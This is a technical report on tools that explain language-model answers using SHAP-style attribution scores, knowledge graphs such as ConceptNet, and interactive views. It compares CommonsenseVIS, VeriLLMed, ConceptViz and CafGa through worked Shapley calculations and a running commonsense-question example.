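# Tools that explain language models with attribution scores, knowledge graphs and interactive views

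## What these tools do and why attribution scores alone fall short

Inspection tools for language models help developers work out why a model gave a particular answer and where it tends to go wrong. Some rely mainly on black-box access, using the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights or internal activations. These tools estimate which parts of the input influenced an answer, compare the result with facts from a database of general or specialist knowledge, and show the comparison in interactive charts. The aim is to use the model's wrong answers to describe what it has failed to learn.

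Two systems serve as the worked cases. *CommonsenseVIS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), presented at the IEEE VIS visualisation conference in October 2023, studies a model that answers everyday commonsense questions. *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to medical diagnosis.

This report uses one question from the earlier study as a running example. A man wants air conditioning while he watches the game on Saturday, and the model has to choose the likely place from five options. The correct answer is "house", but the model chose "movie theatre". Cinemas do have air conditioning, but people don't usually go to one to watch a game. A developer would want to know whether the model lacks a fact about air conditioning, has the fact but didn't use the clue about the game, or simply associates "watch" with "movie", because each problem calls for a different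 fix.

### Scores, concepts and relations

These tools usually start with an attribution score, which measures how much one part of the input raised or lowered a given output. *CafGa* (2025) presents an interactive tool for making explanations from these scores, in which the parts can be words, sentences or whole paragraphs. CommonsenseVIS scores single words with SHAP, which averages a word's contribution over all the orders in which the words could be added to the input. It then highlights in green the words that contributed strongly to the model's answer.

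In the air-conditioning question, "watch the game" had no green background. The expert using the system concluded that the model had not used the one clue that distinguishes a house from a cinema. After rewording the question several times, he also concluded that the model associates "watch" with "movie". These conclusions seem to conflict, because if "watch" made the model favour "movie theatre", it should have had a high score. Wang and colleagues report both conclusions but don't reconcile them.

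Attribution scores may fall short partly because they depend on which unit of text is scored. A score for "watches" is a different quantity from a score for the phrase "watches the game". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, lists the choice of unit among the open difficulties for large language models. Another is deciding what counts as the prediction, since a model usually produces a sequence of words. A multiple-choice question largely avoids this second difficulty because the prediction is one of five options.

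The other main component is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triplets of concept, relation and concept. A concept is a word or phrase represented by a node in the graph, and a relation is a typed link between two concepts. The fact behind the correct answer above is the triplet (air conditioning, AtLocation, house), which comes from ConceptNet. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) describes ConceptNet as a large, freely available set of commonsense assertions. Wang and colleagues report that it has over 8 million nodes and 21 million links, with 36 general types of relation.

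Visual analytics, in which a person analyzes data through linked, interactive charts backed by computation, connects the two. Selecting a group of points in one chart changes what the others display, so the user can move from the whole dataset to one question and back.

### Three gaps in the scores

Attribution scores cover only what is in the input, and the fact needed to answer a commonsense question is usually missing from it. Wang and colleagues give the example of taking an umbrella when it rains, where the unstated reason is that an umbrella protects against rain. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) likewise treats the link between the question's concept and the answer's concept as implicit knowledge. In the running example, no word states that houses have air conditioning or that people watch games at home, so a developer can't find either fact in the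 scores for "man", "air conditioning" and "Saturday".

Knowing the relation isn't enough either, because its meaning depends on context. An umbrella protects against rain on one day and sun on another. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) designed *CommonsenseQA*, the benchmark that contains the air-conditioning question, so that context would decide the answer. They took one question concept and three answer concepts from ConceptNet, where all three had the same relation to the question concept. Crowd workers then wrote one question for each answer concept, with that concept as the only correct answer.

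For the concept "river" and the relation AtLocation, the three answers were "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". One question asks where to stand to see falling water and stay dry (the bridge), and another asks where to hold up a cup to catch water (the waterfall). The workers also added two wrong options to each question, one of which came from ConceptNet and had the same relation. At least four of the five options therefore share the relation, so a model that has learned only the relation can rule out at most one.

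The crowd workers never saw the name of the relation, and Talmor and colleagues found that they often asked about something else. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" comes from an AtLocation triplet but is about social convention. When a tool groups questions by relation, low accuracy on "AtLocation questions" may therefore have little to do with locations.

The third gap is scale. An attribution explains one answer to one question. Wang and colleagues tested their model on 1,221 questions and it got 71.00% of them right, which leaves about 354 errors. Reading all of those with green highlights would produce 354 small observations. A developer wants to know something broader, such as under what circumstances the model handles causes badly, and answering that requires grouping the examples and comparing the groups.

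Xiang and colleagues start from similar complaints in medicine. Developers can't easily identify patterns across failed cases, and they don't know which errors to look at first. They also often lack the medical training to say what is wrong with a model's reasoning.

### What the developers asked for

Wang and colleagues turned the gaps into a design by meeting three specialists in natural language processing every week for about six months. One was a doctoral candidate working on commonsense reasoning and a co-author of the paper, one had a doctorate in human-computer interaction, and the third was a research scientist at a media company. Their existing routine was to start from accuracy, pull out the wrong answers, and write down by hand what knowledge each question needed. They would then check attribution scores and edit a few inputs to test a hunch. They found this tedious and hard to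 extend to larger sets. Four requirements came out of the meetings:

1. Reveal the commonsense knowledge in the data: the concepts that a question mentions and the unstated relations that connect them.
2. Summarise the model's performance by concept, by relation and by context. The co-author argued that relations summarise better than concepts, of which there are far too many. The media researcher wanted context as well, for example to see whether a model distinguishes an adult using a stapler from a child using one.
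3. Infer how the model reasons about relations, by comparing the concepts that mattered to its answer with those that a person would need.
4. Allow the user to probe the model by changing an input and rerunning it, and to edit the model so as to correct specific knowledge.

The third requirement needs the strongest evidence. High scores for "air conditioning" and "game" would fit a model that had connected the two through knowledge about homes equally as well as one that had picked up a statistical association between those words and "house". The comparison can suggest that a relation is missing, but it is much weaker as proof that one is present. That is presumably why probing follows it in the list.

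Xiang and colleagues worked with five developers who had one to six years of experience, meeting them every two weeks for six months. The study's five requirements overlap heavily with the earlier four. They are accessible medical knowledge as a reference, error rates broken down by type, guidance from overall figures to the problems most worth investigating, recurring patterns across cases, and close inspection of single cases. The requirements do not include probing or editing. When two of the developers wanted to test a suspected weakness, they changed the prompt outside the system.

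The knowledge graph also plays a different role in each. Any user of CommonsenseVIS can judge whether a house is a sensible place for air conditioning, and can disregard ConceptNet when it is wrong. The developers in the medical study wanted a graph because they couldn't make such judgements themselves, so its errors and omissions are harder for them to catch. Both sets of requirements come from very small groups who worked closely with the designers, and are better read as specifications for these tools than as evidence of what developers in general need.

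### From input to display

CommonsenseVIS starts with a set of questions, a model and ConceptNet. After the model answers each question, SHAP gives each word an attribution score, and the words with large positive scores become the "model concepts". Separately, the system matches words and short phrases in the question to ConceptNet and looks for reference paths, which are chains of at most two relations that lead to the correct answer.

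The next step measures how much the model concepts overlap with the concepts that ConceptNet marks as relevant, and a second test checks whether the model seems to have learned the relation between question and answer. Three linked displays show the results: a global view of the whole dataset, a subset view of groups of similar questions, and an instance view of single questions. For the air-conditioning question, the user can see in the instance view that "watch the game" is not highlighted and that the answer is wrong, then rewrite the question and run it again.

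VeriLLMed follows the same outline but uses the model's stated reasoning path instead of attribution scores. Its prompt instructs the model to return a diagnosis and this path, written as a series of diseases and symptoms joined by directed relations. The system matches these to a biomedical knowledge graph, builds reference paths from the question's symptoms and diseases to the correct diagnosis, and looks for places where the model's path departs from them.

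A written path gives the developer explicit intermediate steps, which attribution scores do not. But the path is only more model output, whereas an attribution score is based on how the output responds when the input changes. Xiang and colleagues chose structured paths because earlier research had found free-form explanations incomplete or unfaithful to the model's reasoning. Structure makes the paths easier to compare, but it does not guarantee that the written steps determined the diagnosis.

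The studies differ in their models as well as their methods. Wang and colleagues examined UnifiedQA, an open-source question-answering model built on Google's T5 and trained on many question-answering datasets. The medical study used GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI offers through a paid interface without making the weights public. (The paper's limitations section describes the demonstration as using open-source models, which is inconsistent with this.) GPT-5-mini answered 81.5% of 530 diagnosis questions correctly. The two accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to judge which system is the better tool.

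### Tools that read internal activations

A different line of work opens the model up. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, built a visual system for exploring the activations of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with public weights. Single neurons in such a model tend to respond to several unrelated things. ConceptViz therefore relies on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express an activation vector $x$ as a longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then reconstruct the original from it:

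$$z = f(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

Here $f$ is a nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$. In this case $x$ has 2,304 entries and $z$ has 16,384, each of which is a "feature" that ideally stands for one idea. The user types in an idea, such as "plant", and the system finds features whose machine-written descriptions resemble it. ("Concept" in ConceptViz means an idea of this kind, with no knowledge graph involved.)

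The user can then test a feature by adding a multiple of its column in $W_{dec}$ to the model's activations (steering) and watching how the text changes. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the model continued a sentence about a garden by focusing on plants when a plant feature was strengthened, and shifted towards surroundings and emotions when it was suppressed. The same feature also responded strongly to a passage in which "plant" meant a factory, which the user had not expected from the feature's description.

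Steering intervenes inside the model, which rewording a question can't do, but it requires access to the model's internals. ConceptViz needs the model's activations and a set of autoencoders trained on that model, so an outside developer couldn't apply it to GPT-5-mini. ConceptViz also has no external reference for what the model ought to know. Analyses of model components are also hard for non-specialists to read. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) addresses this problem with a web application that adds written explanations, generated by a vision-language model, to the charts.

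Li and colleagues class CommonsenseVIS among tools that explore a model from outside by manipulating inputs and analysing outputs. This fits its attribution scores and input probing, but three other features need access to the model's internals. The scatter plots in its global view are two-dimensional maps of the model's embeddings, the vectors in which it encodes text. The test for learned relations also uses embeddings, and editing changes the model's weights. VeriLLMed avoids using the model's embeddings for its map by drawing it from the knowledge graph. A developer running CommonsenseVIS on a model like GPT-5-mini would have to replace the scatter plots in a similar way, and would lose the relation test and editing.

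## Scoring which parts of the input mattered

CommonsenseVIS gets its green highlights from SHAP, a family of methods that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. In its black-box form, SHAP removes parts of the input, reruns the model, and uses the Shapley value to divide the change in the output among the parts. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for sharing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are pieces of text and the payoff is a number from the model's output.

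### From removed text to a score

In the air-conditioning question, the units could be two phrases, "air conditioning" (A) and "watches the game" (G), with the rest of the question left in place. The output is the probability that the model gives to "house". The table shows invented probabilities for two models. Unlike the real model, both favour the right answer.

| Phrases left in the question | Model 1 | Model 2 |
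|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| G only | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For Model 1, adding A to the question before G raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.30, a gain of 0.10. Adding A after G raises it from 0.40 to 0.70, a gain of 0.30. The Shapley value for A is the average of these gains, 0.20. Adding G raises the probability by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.30.

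With more units there are more orders to average over. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ units and $v(S)$ is the output when only the units in $S$ are present, the score for unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the gain from adding $i$ to the units in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those units come before $i$. With two units, the fraction is one half for either choice of $S$.

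In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) list the properties that make this rule attractive. The scores add up to the total change in the output (efficiency), here 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, the rise from 0.20 to 0.70. Two units that contribute equally in every combination get equal scores (symmetry), and a unit that never changes the output gets zero (the null player property). Shapley values are also linear, so the scores for the difference between two outputs equal the differences between the two outputs' scores.

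The averaging has a cost, however. In Model 1, A adds 0.10 on its own and G adds 0.20 on its own, which makes 0.30. Together they add 0.50. The extra 0.20 is their interaction, and it appears only when both phrases are present:

$$0.70 - 0.30 - 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.20$$

The Shapley value gives each phrase half of the interaction, which is 0.10. Adding this to each phrase's own effect gives A a score of 0.20 (0.10 + 0.10) and G a score of 0.30 (0.20 + 0.10).

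Model 2 has no interaction, so A always adds 0.20 and G always adds 0.30. Its Shapley values are therefore 0.20 and 0.30, the same as Model 1's. A developer couldn't tell from the highlights which model responds to the combination of air conditioning and a game. This is a serious limitation for commonsense questions, where the developer wants to know about a relation between concepts.

Shapley values can also understate the importance of units whose effects overlap. Suppose that "watches", "game" and "Saturday" all suggest an outing, and that any one of them is enough to push a model towards "movie theatre". The Shapley value splits the credit among them, and each share may be too small to highlight. If "watch" led the real model to "movie theatre", this could explain why it wasn't highlighted. Scoring the whole phrase as one unit would be one way to check.

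### The number of model runs

Each unit is either present or absent, so $n$ units give $2^n$ versions of the input. According to Wang and colleagues, CommonsenseQA questions have 13 words on average, so a typical question has 8,192 versions. Testing every version of all 1,221 questions in their test set would take about ten million runs.

SHAP tools avoid most of this computation by sampling. The usual black-box method, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of the versions and records each one as a row of ones and zeros showing which units were present. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from the rows, and each unit's coefficient is its score. Versions that are nearly empty or nearly complete get the largest weights. The coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression includes every possible version, and are estimates if it uses a sample.

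Wang and colleagues found that SHAP, even with sampling, could take several hours for thousands of examples, so they computed the scores in advance and loaded them into the interface. This works well for a fixed test set, but a question that a user rewords would need a new calculation before the interface could highlight it correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the wait with faster attribution methods, data sampling, caching and parallel computing.

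Leave-one-out is the alternative that needs the fewest runs. It removes each unit from the full input once, which takes $n + 1$ runs. For Model 1 it gives A a score of 0.30 and G a score of 0.40. These sum to 0.70 because each score includes the whole interaction. Leave-one-out also fails when units are redundant. If either of two phrases is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

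Naudot and colleagues also tested a sliding window as a compromise. This method calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring units while keeping everything outside the window in place, then moves the window along by one unit and averages the results. Two units that never share a window are never removed together, so the redundancy problem could still arise when a question opens with one clue and closes with another.

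### What to remove and what to measure

Removing a phrase from a sentence, unlike removing a player from a game, can break the grammar. Deleting both phrases from the running example leaves something like "A man wants while he on Saturday", and the score then includes the model's reaction to the error. A tool could instead replace each phrase with a mask or a neutral phrase such as "something", but then the score measures the difference between the original words and the substitute. Naudot and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using lists of symptoms, which still read normally when one item is missing.

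Scoring also requires a starting point from which to measure gains. A language model produces an answer even to an empty prompt, so Naudot and colleagues measure gains from that answer instead of from zero. In *CafGa*, users put the instructions in a fixed template and the text to be explained in a separate field, and the tool removes pieces only from that text. When all of the text is removed, the model still has the instructions, which get no score.

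The choice of which output to explain matters as much. When the model answers "movie theatre" instead of the correct "house", the highlights in CommonsenseVIS show what favoured "movie theatre" but not what favoured "house". If "air conditioning" scored 0.15 for "movie theatre" and 0.20 for "house", the display would highlight it as support for the wrong answer, even though it favours the right one by 0.05. Because Shapley values are linear, a tool can find this contrast by subtracting one set of scores from the other.

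The scale of the output can also change the result. Model 2 has no interaction when the output is a probability, but the same four numbers give an interaction of about −0.13 on the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for probabilities. A small interaction may therefore reflect the choice of scale more than the model.

When the model writes free text, the tool first has to turn the text into a number. CafGa lets the user define a test, such as whether the response contains "no", and measures how often the response passes. Naudot and colleagues convert each response into an embedding and measure its cosine similarity to the response for the full input. This works for any text, but it compares whole responses. Similarity falls when a reply names the same disease but explains it differently, and it may fall only slightly when the named disease is all that changes. For a diagnosis model,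 testing whether the named disease changed would be closer to what the developer wants to know.

### Words, phrases or sentences

A tool can't always get the score for a phrase by adding up the scores of its words, because scores depend on how the text is divided. Suppose that the probability of "house" rises by 0.30 only when "watches", "game" and "air conditioning" are all present. If these are three separate units, each gets 0.10, so "watches" and "game" together have 0.20. If "watches the game" is one unit, the 0.30 is split between only two units, and the phrase gets 0.15.

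CafGa leaves this choice to the user, who can also make any phrase a separate unit. In the worked example, GPT-4o-mini decides whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant's only dish is steak tartare and the customer doesn't want to eat raw meat, so the model correctly answers "no". When whole sentences are scored, the two that contain these facts receive high scores. For more detail, the user separates phrases such as "signature and only dish", which also receive high scores.

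The tool checks such explanations with a fidelity score. It removes the highest-scoring units one after another and plots how far the output moves from the original, then does the same while adding them to an empty input. If the attribution scores are good, the output should move away from the original quickly in the first test and back towards it quickly in the second. The horizontal axis counts words because counting units would favor large ones. Splitting the sentences in the restaurant example raised fidelity from 0.77 to 0.96.

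The attribution scores are not enough to support *CafGa*'s conclusion that the user had confirmed the model's correct reasoning. High scores for "only dish" and for the dislike of raw meat would also fit a model that treats each as a separate reason to answer no, as Model 2 does with its two phrases. The fidelity score can't distinguish between these explanations either. It relies on removing text, as the attribution scores do, and *CafGa* acknowledges that this makes the check partly circular.

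CafGa's user study had two stages. In the first, ten people who had never worked with attribution explanations used the tool to make them. Six had machine-learning experience and four were novices. They worked on five types of task: answering questions about a passage, judging the sentiment of reviews, finding errors in prompts, combining several facts, and understanding long articles. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users rated the tool's ease of use 5.0 on average, and the novices rated it 3.0. But the novices rated the tool slightly higher than the experienced users did for helping them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8).

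In the second stage, four experts compared ten sets of explanations, each with one made by a participant and two made automatically, by MExGen and PartitionSHAP. MExGen starts with large blocks of text and repeatedly splits the one with the highest score. The experts chose the human-made explanation as most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. The human-made explanations did best when the model had to combine several facts, where they were chosen 75% of the time. On the prompt-error tasks, they tied with PartitionSHAP at 50% each.

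If each expert saw all ten sets, these percentages come from about 40 choices. The experts picked the explanation they felt best informed them of the model's logic, but the study didn't check whether they had understood that logic correctly. The results are reasonable evidence that people prefer units that match the meaning of a text, but an explanation that is easy to follow can still be wrong about the model.

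### Models that answer through an API

Commercial models used through an API often return sampled text, which can differ from one run to the next. This variation breaks the efficiency property. In Model 1, both scores use the output with only A present. It is the end point when A is added first and the starting point when G is added second. If the tool runs the model separately for each use and gets 0.30 for the first and 0.36 for the second, A's score stays at 0.20 but G's falls to 0.27, so the total is 0.47 instead of 0.50.

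Naudot and colleagues show that symmetry and the null player property still hold, but only conditionally. A unit's score is zero if its measured effect is zero in every combination. When outputs are random, an irrelevant phrase will rarely have measured effects of exactly zero, so in practice it gets a small positive or negative score. A display that colours every non-zero score would therefore be misleading.

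One remedy is to run each version of the input once, store the result and reuse it. This restores efficiency and also saves many runs, as the figures for ten units show:

| Method | Model runs for ten units | Scores add up to the total change | Equal units get equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new run for every use | 10,240 | No | Yes |
| Shapley value, stored results | 1,024 | Yes | Yes |
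| Sliding window of three units | About 64 | No | No |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes |

Naudot and colleagues warn that storing results may make the model look less variable than it is. The scores will add up exactly even if each one depends on a single unrepresentative response, and recalculating them could change the highlights. Averaging several responses for each version of the input reduces the noise but doesn't by itself make the scores add up. A tool can do both by storing the averages.

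They tried the four methods on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms, and treated each symptom as a unit. The scores from stored results stayed close to those from the full calculation with new runs. Leave-one-out varied much more as the number of symptoms changed, and the sliding window fell in between. The comparison is limited because the full calculation used as the standard was noisy, and closeness to it doesn't show that the scores would help anyone find an error.

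CafGa requests ten responses for every altered input and uses the share that pass the user's test, so a single response changes the result by 0.1. KernelSHAP combines many altered inputs, which evens out some of this noise. For a text with $n$ units, the SHAP library's sampling limit is $2n + 2048$ altered inputs, enough to cover every version of a text with up to 11 units. At ten responses per input, reaching that limit takes more than 20,000 responses to explain one answer. In its interactive mode, CafGa instead sets the limit by multiplying the acceptable waiting time by the rate at which the API accepts requests.

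Scoring ten units in each of the 530 diagnosis questions from the VeriLLMed study would take about 540,000 runs if results are stored and each version gets one response, or 5.4 million if each gets ten. Models that reason before answering need more computation per run. Computing scores in advance would still keep the interface responsive, but the developer would have to complete all those runs first.

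### Scores for pairs of units

Tools can also report the interaction directly, as a separate score for a pair. For units $i$ and $j$, with a set $T$ of other units already present, the calculation is the one from the two-phrase example:

$$v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of this quantity over all possible sets $T$. It is 0.20 for Model 1 and zero for Model 2, so it distinguishes the two models, which single scores could not do. But a 13-word question has 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, and it is hard to estimate the index for all of them from a limited number of runs.

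Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use ProxySHAP to reduce the computation needed to estimate interactions. It runs the model on a sample of altered inputs and trains a set of decision trees to predict the output from the units that are present. It can then calculate the trees' interactions exactly, without running the original model again. Because the trees only imitate the model, an optional second step estimates the interactions in their remaining errors and adds them to the result.

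The second step doesn't always help, because its own estimates become very noisy for larger groups of units. With $m$ sampled inputs and groups of up to $k$ units, their variance grows in proportion to $n^{k-1}/m$. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units, or when $m$ is far larger than $n^{k-1}$. A short commonsense question has fewer than 30 units, but a detailed medical case split into words probably has more.

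ProxySHAP had lower errors than two leading alternatives, ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, across 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image-text pairs. Its accuracy depends on how closely the trees approximate the model, and tuning them takes a lot of computation. Many of the models for tabular data were also built from decision trees, which may have favoured ProxySHAP, but it still outperformed the alternatives on other kinds of model.

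Random outputs make interactions harder to estimate than single scores. In Model 1, the interaction combines four probabilities. If a tool estimates each of them from ten responses, the interaction of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.29, so the tool couldn't reliably distinguish it from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 330 responses for each of the four versions.

Even an accurate interaction score doesn't identify the relation. Like the single scores, it can't distinguish the model's knowledge about homes from a statistical association with "house".

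### Failures that input scores don't reveal

Highlighting words can explain a wrong answer only if the problem shows up as too much or too little weight on some part of the input. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens when models fail on standard benchmarks. They located the first token (a word or piece of a word) at which a response went wrong, then looked for an alternative token that would have put the model back on a correct path. They tried to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

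Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation rather than removing text. This method passes the logit difference backwards through the network, dividing it among the components of each layer until it reaches the input tokens. A token with a positive score pushed the model towards the error, and one with a negative score pushed it towards the alternative. When these scores did not explain the error, they traced the connections between layers in an attribution graph. Both steps require the model's weights and activations. They studied failures from two open Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

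| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Share suitable for analysis | Suitable failures visible in input scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | Majority |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% | Majority |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | Majority |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | Many unexplained, even with the graph |

A more detailed analysis covers 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. Input scores didn't reveal the problem in 23 of them, leaving 34 (60%) where it was visible. (These counts don't match the table, whose shares imply about 145 suitable failures on those three benchmarks.) In a first round of labelling, input scores or the graph explained 18 of 21 failures on IFEval and 12 of 19 on EvalPlus, but only 5 of 16 on MATH.

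Two human annotators judged what counted as "visible", which was difficult. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on the category for 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases.

The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant token. In one IFEval example, the user asked for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without commas, and the smallest model soon wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction had not made that comma less likely. In a 4-billion-parameter version of the model, it clearly did. As with the missing highlight on "watch the game", a person can see which words should have mattered.

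A MATH example shows why the method sometimes fails. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, the model chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. It had got the calculation wrong, though no word in the problem was misleading and it hadn't overlooked an instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that finding out how the error arose would require tracing individual neurons.

The most important limit on these results is that Tan and colleagues excluded about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2, because they found no single token that would have fixed the response. The excluded failures might be harder to explain, particularly where small errors accumulated, but the study didn't analyse them, so it would be wrong to count them as failures of attribution. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem because the wrong answer and the correct alternative are both known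 from the start.

In a separate test on 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong output token. They had to mask 1.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 using a simpler method based on gradients. The high-scoring tokens therefore had a real effect on the output. But a model that no longer prefers one wrong token may still not produce the right answer, and masking an instruction about commas would not be a sensible way to fix the failure.

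The main implication for black-box tools is that some errors cannot be usefully explained in terms of input words. Even when computed with full access to the model, input scores left 23 of 57 failures unexplained, and SHAP also produces a number for each part of the input.

The 60% figure doesn't carry over to SHAP, however, because Tan and colleagues didn't test any Shapley-based method, and their models were small and worked on different tasks. The study also doesn't show that black-box scores are less accurate. SHAP measures how the output responds to altered inputs, while relevance propagation relies on approximations inside the network, so either could reveal a problem that the other misses.

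Input scores can also highlight text that had nothing to do with the answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven popular attribution methods by hiding the relevant information in a longer, irrelevant text, so they knew where the high scores should be. The methods often gave weight to the irrelevant parts, and the problem got worse as the text got longer. There is much more room for this error in a long patient history than in a 13-word commonsense question.

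## Finding the relevant concepts and relations

To recognize that a highlight is on the wrong word, a developer has to know which word should be highlighted. CommonsenseVIS and VeriLLMed both take their standard for what is relevant from a knowledge graph. For each question, reference paths from the knowledge graph form a smaller graph of what the model should have taken into account. A mistake in this smaller graph can make a sound answer look faulty or hide a real fault.

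| Step | CommonsenseVIS | VeriLLMed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,221 from CommonsenseQA | 530 from MedQA |
| Knowledge graph | ConceptNet | iBKH |
| Finding concepts in the text | Every phrase of one to three words | A language model lists diseases and symptoms |
| Matching them to nodes | Same words after lemmatisation, longest match preferred | Exact name, then embedding similarity of at least 0.9, then a language model's choice |
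| Searching for paths | Up to two links (hops) | Shortest directed paths, no stated limit |
| Removing irrelevant paths | No step described | A language model chooses |

### What ConceptNet contains

The knowledge graph described in *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) gets 18.1 million of its roughly 21 million links, and most of its non-English vocabulary, from Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers. Its everyday facts come largely from Open Mind Common Sense, a crowdsourcing project, and from online games that collect common knowledge from players. About 1.5 million of its 8 million nodes are English.

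The 36 relation types reflect this mixture. AtLocation, UsedFor, Causes, CapableOf and HasPrerequisite express facts about the world. Synonym, FormOf and EtymologicallyRelatedTo are about words, and ExternalURL points to an entry in another database. RelatedTo means only that two terms are related in some way, so a developer can learn very little from a path that relies on it about what the model should have known. Talmor and colleagues left out RelatedTo and IsA when they built CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their path search also leaves them out.

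A ConceptNet node is usually a word or phrase rather than a meaning, so the metal "lead" and the verb "lead" share one node. This makes matching easy, because the text of a question is ambiguous in the same way. But a path can enter a node through one meaning and leave through another. In the air-conditioning question, a path could go from watching a game, through "watch", to something related to clocks.

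### From the air-conditioning question to a graph

CommonsenseVIS first looks up every run of one, two or three words in the question. It reduces each word to its dictionary form (lemmatisation), so "wants" becomes "want", and drops punctuation and stop words such as "a" and "the". Where matches overlap, it keeps the longest, so "air conditioning" replaces "air" and "conditioning". Wang and colleagues' list for this question begins with "man", "want" and "air conditioning".

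The three-word limit affects whether the graph can capture the clue that the model missed. "Watches the game" is short enough to match as a phrase if ConceptNet has a node for it. Otherwise, "watch" and "game" enter the graph as separate concepts, and neither alone suggests a house. "Watches the game on Saturday" is too long to match. The limit is stricter than the one in CommonsenseQA, which allows concepts of up to four words.

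The matching method resembles an earlier one in *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a system that uses ConceptNet to answer commonsense questions. In the paper's example, "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", simple matching finds "watch tv", "watch", "tv", "close", "sort" and "pain", among others. Preferring the longest match would remove "watch" and "tv", but it would not remove "sort", which is irrelevant to the answer, or settle whether "close" means nearby or shut.

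Lemmatisation can also cause a tool to miss facts. Earlier versions of ConceptNet stored "drive" and "driving" as one node, but in version 5.5 Speer and colleagues gave them separate nodes joined by a FormOf link. A tool that reduces "driving" to "drive" must use one of its two hops to cross that link before it can reach any fact stored under "driving".

The next step is the path search. CommonsenseQA labels "air conditioning" as the question concept and "house" as the answer, and a single AtLocation link joins them. (If a dataset has no such label, the system can use the word in the question with the strongest estimated relation to the correct answer.) CommonsenseVIS then adds the other matched concepts that lie within two hops. Two invented paths show what this can bring in:

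- game → television → house
- man → person → house

The first would explain why the game matters. The second is just as short and its facts are just as reasonable, but it is irrelevant to the question. The search has no criterion for choosing between them. In another case from the study, an expert noticed that the model had ignored "man" and "want", which the reference graph included, and decided for himself that neither was important.

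A more serious problem is that cinemas have air conditioning too, so the AtLocation link supports the model's wrong answer as well as the right one. Users can discover this in CommonsenseVIS by hovering over each answer option to see its relations to the concepts in the question. But the reference graph leads only to the correct answer, so it doesn't compare the support for each option. Lin and colleagues built a separate graph for every option because their system had to choose among them.

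The missing knowledge is about where people watch games, and one relation label can't cover both parts of the problem. Questions in the dataset often need more than one kind of knowledge. Talmor and colleagues annotated 100 questions with the kinds of commonsense needed to answer them and found an average of 1.75 per question. Each question still has only one relation label, which is AtLocation for 47.3% of questions and Causes for 17.3%.

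### How far to search

Wang and colleagues limited the search to two hops to balance coverage against computation. They acknowledge that some concepts within this limit are irrelevant and that some important ones lie beyond it. Extending the search would find more of the important concepts but also more irrelevant ones. If a common word had 200 links, and each of its neighbours also had 200, two hops would reach up to 40,000 nodes and three up to 8 million, as many as ConceptNet has. Real searches reach fewer because the paths overlap, but a highly connected word such as "person" can link almost any two everyday concepts.

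Lin and colleagues searched for paths of up to three hops and then pruned them. They trained embeddings on the graph, used them to estimate how plausible each triplet was, and multiplied the estimates along each path. A path of three links that each scored 0.9 would get 0.73, but if one of those links scored 0.3 instead, the path would get 0.24. They dropped paths that scored below a threshold.

This removes doubtful facts, but it would not remove the path from "man" to "house", because the score depends only on the triplets, not on the question. KagNet also has an attention mechanism that learns to give some paths less weight. A developer reading a list of paths in CommonsenseVIS has to decide how much weight to give each one.

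### The 91-in-100 check

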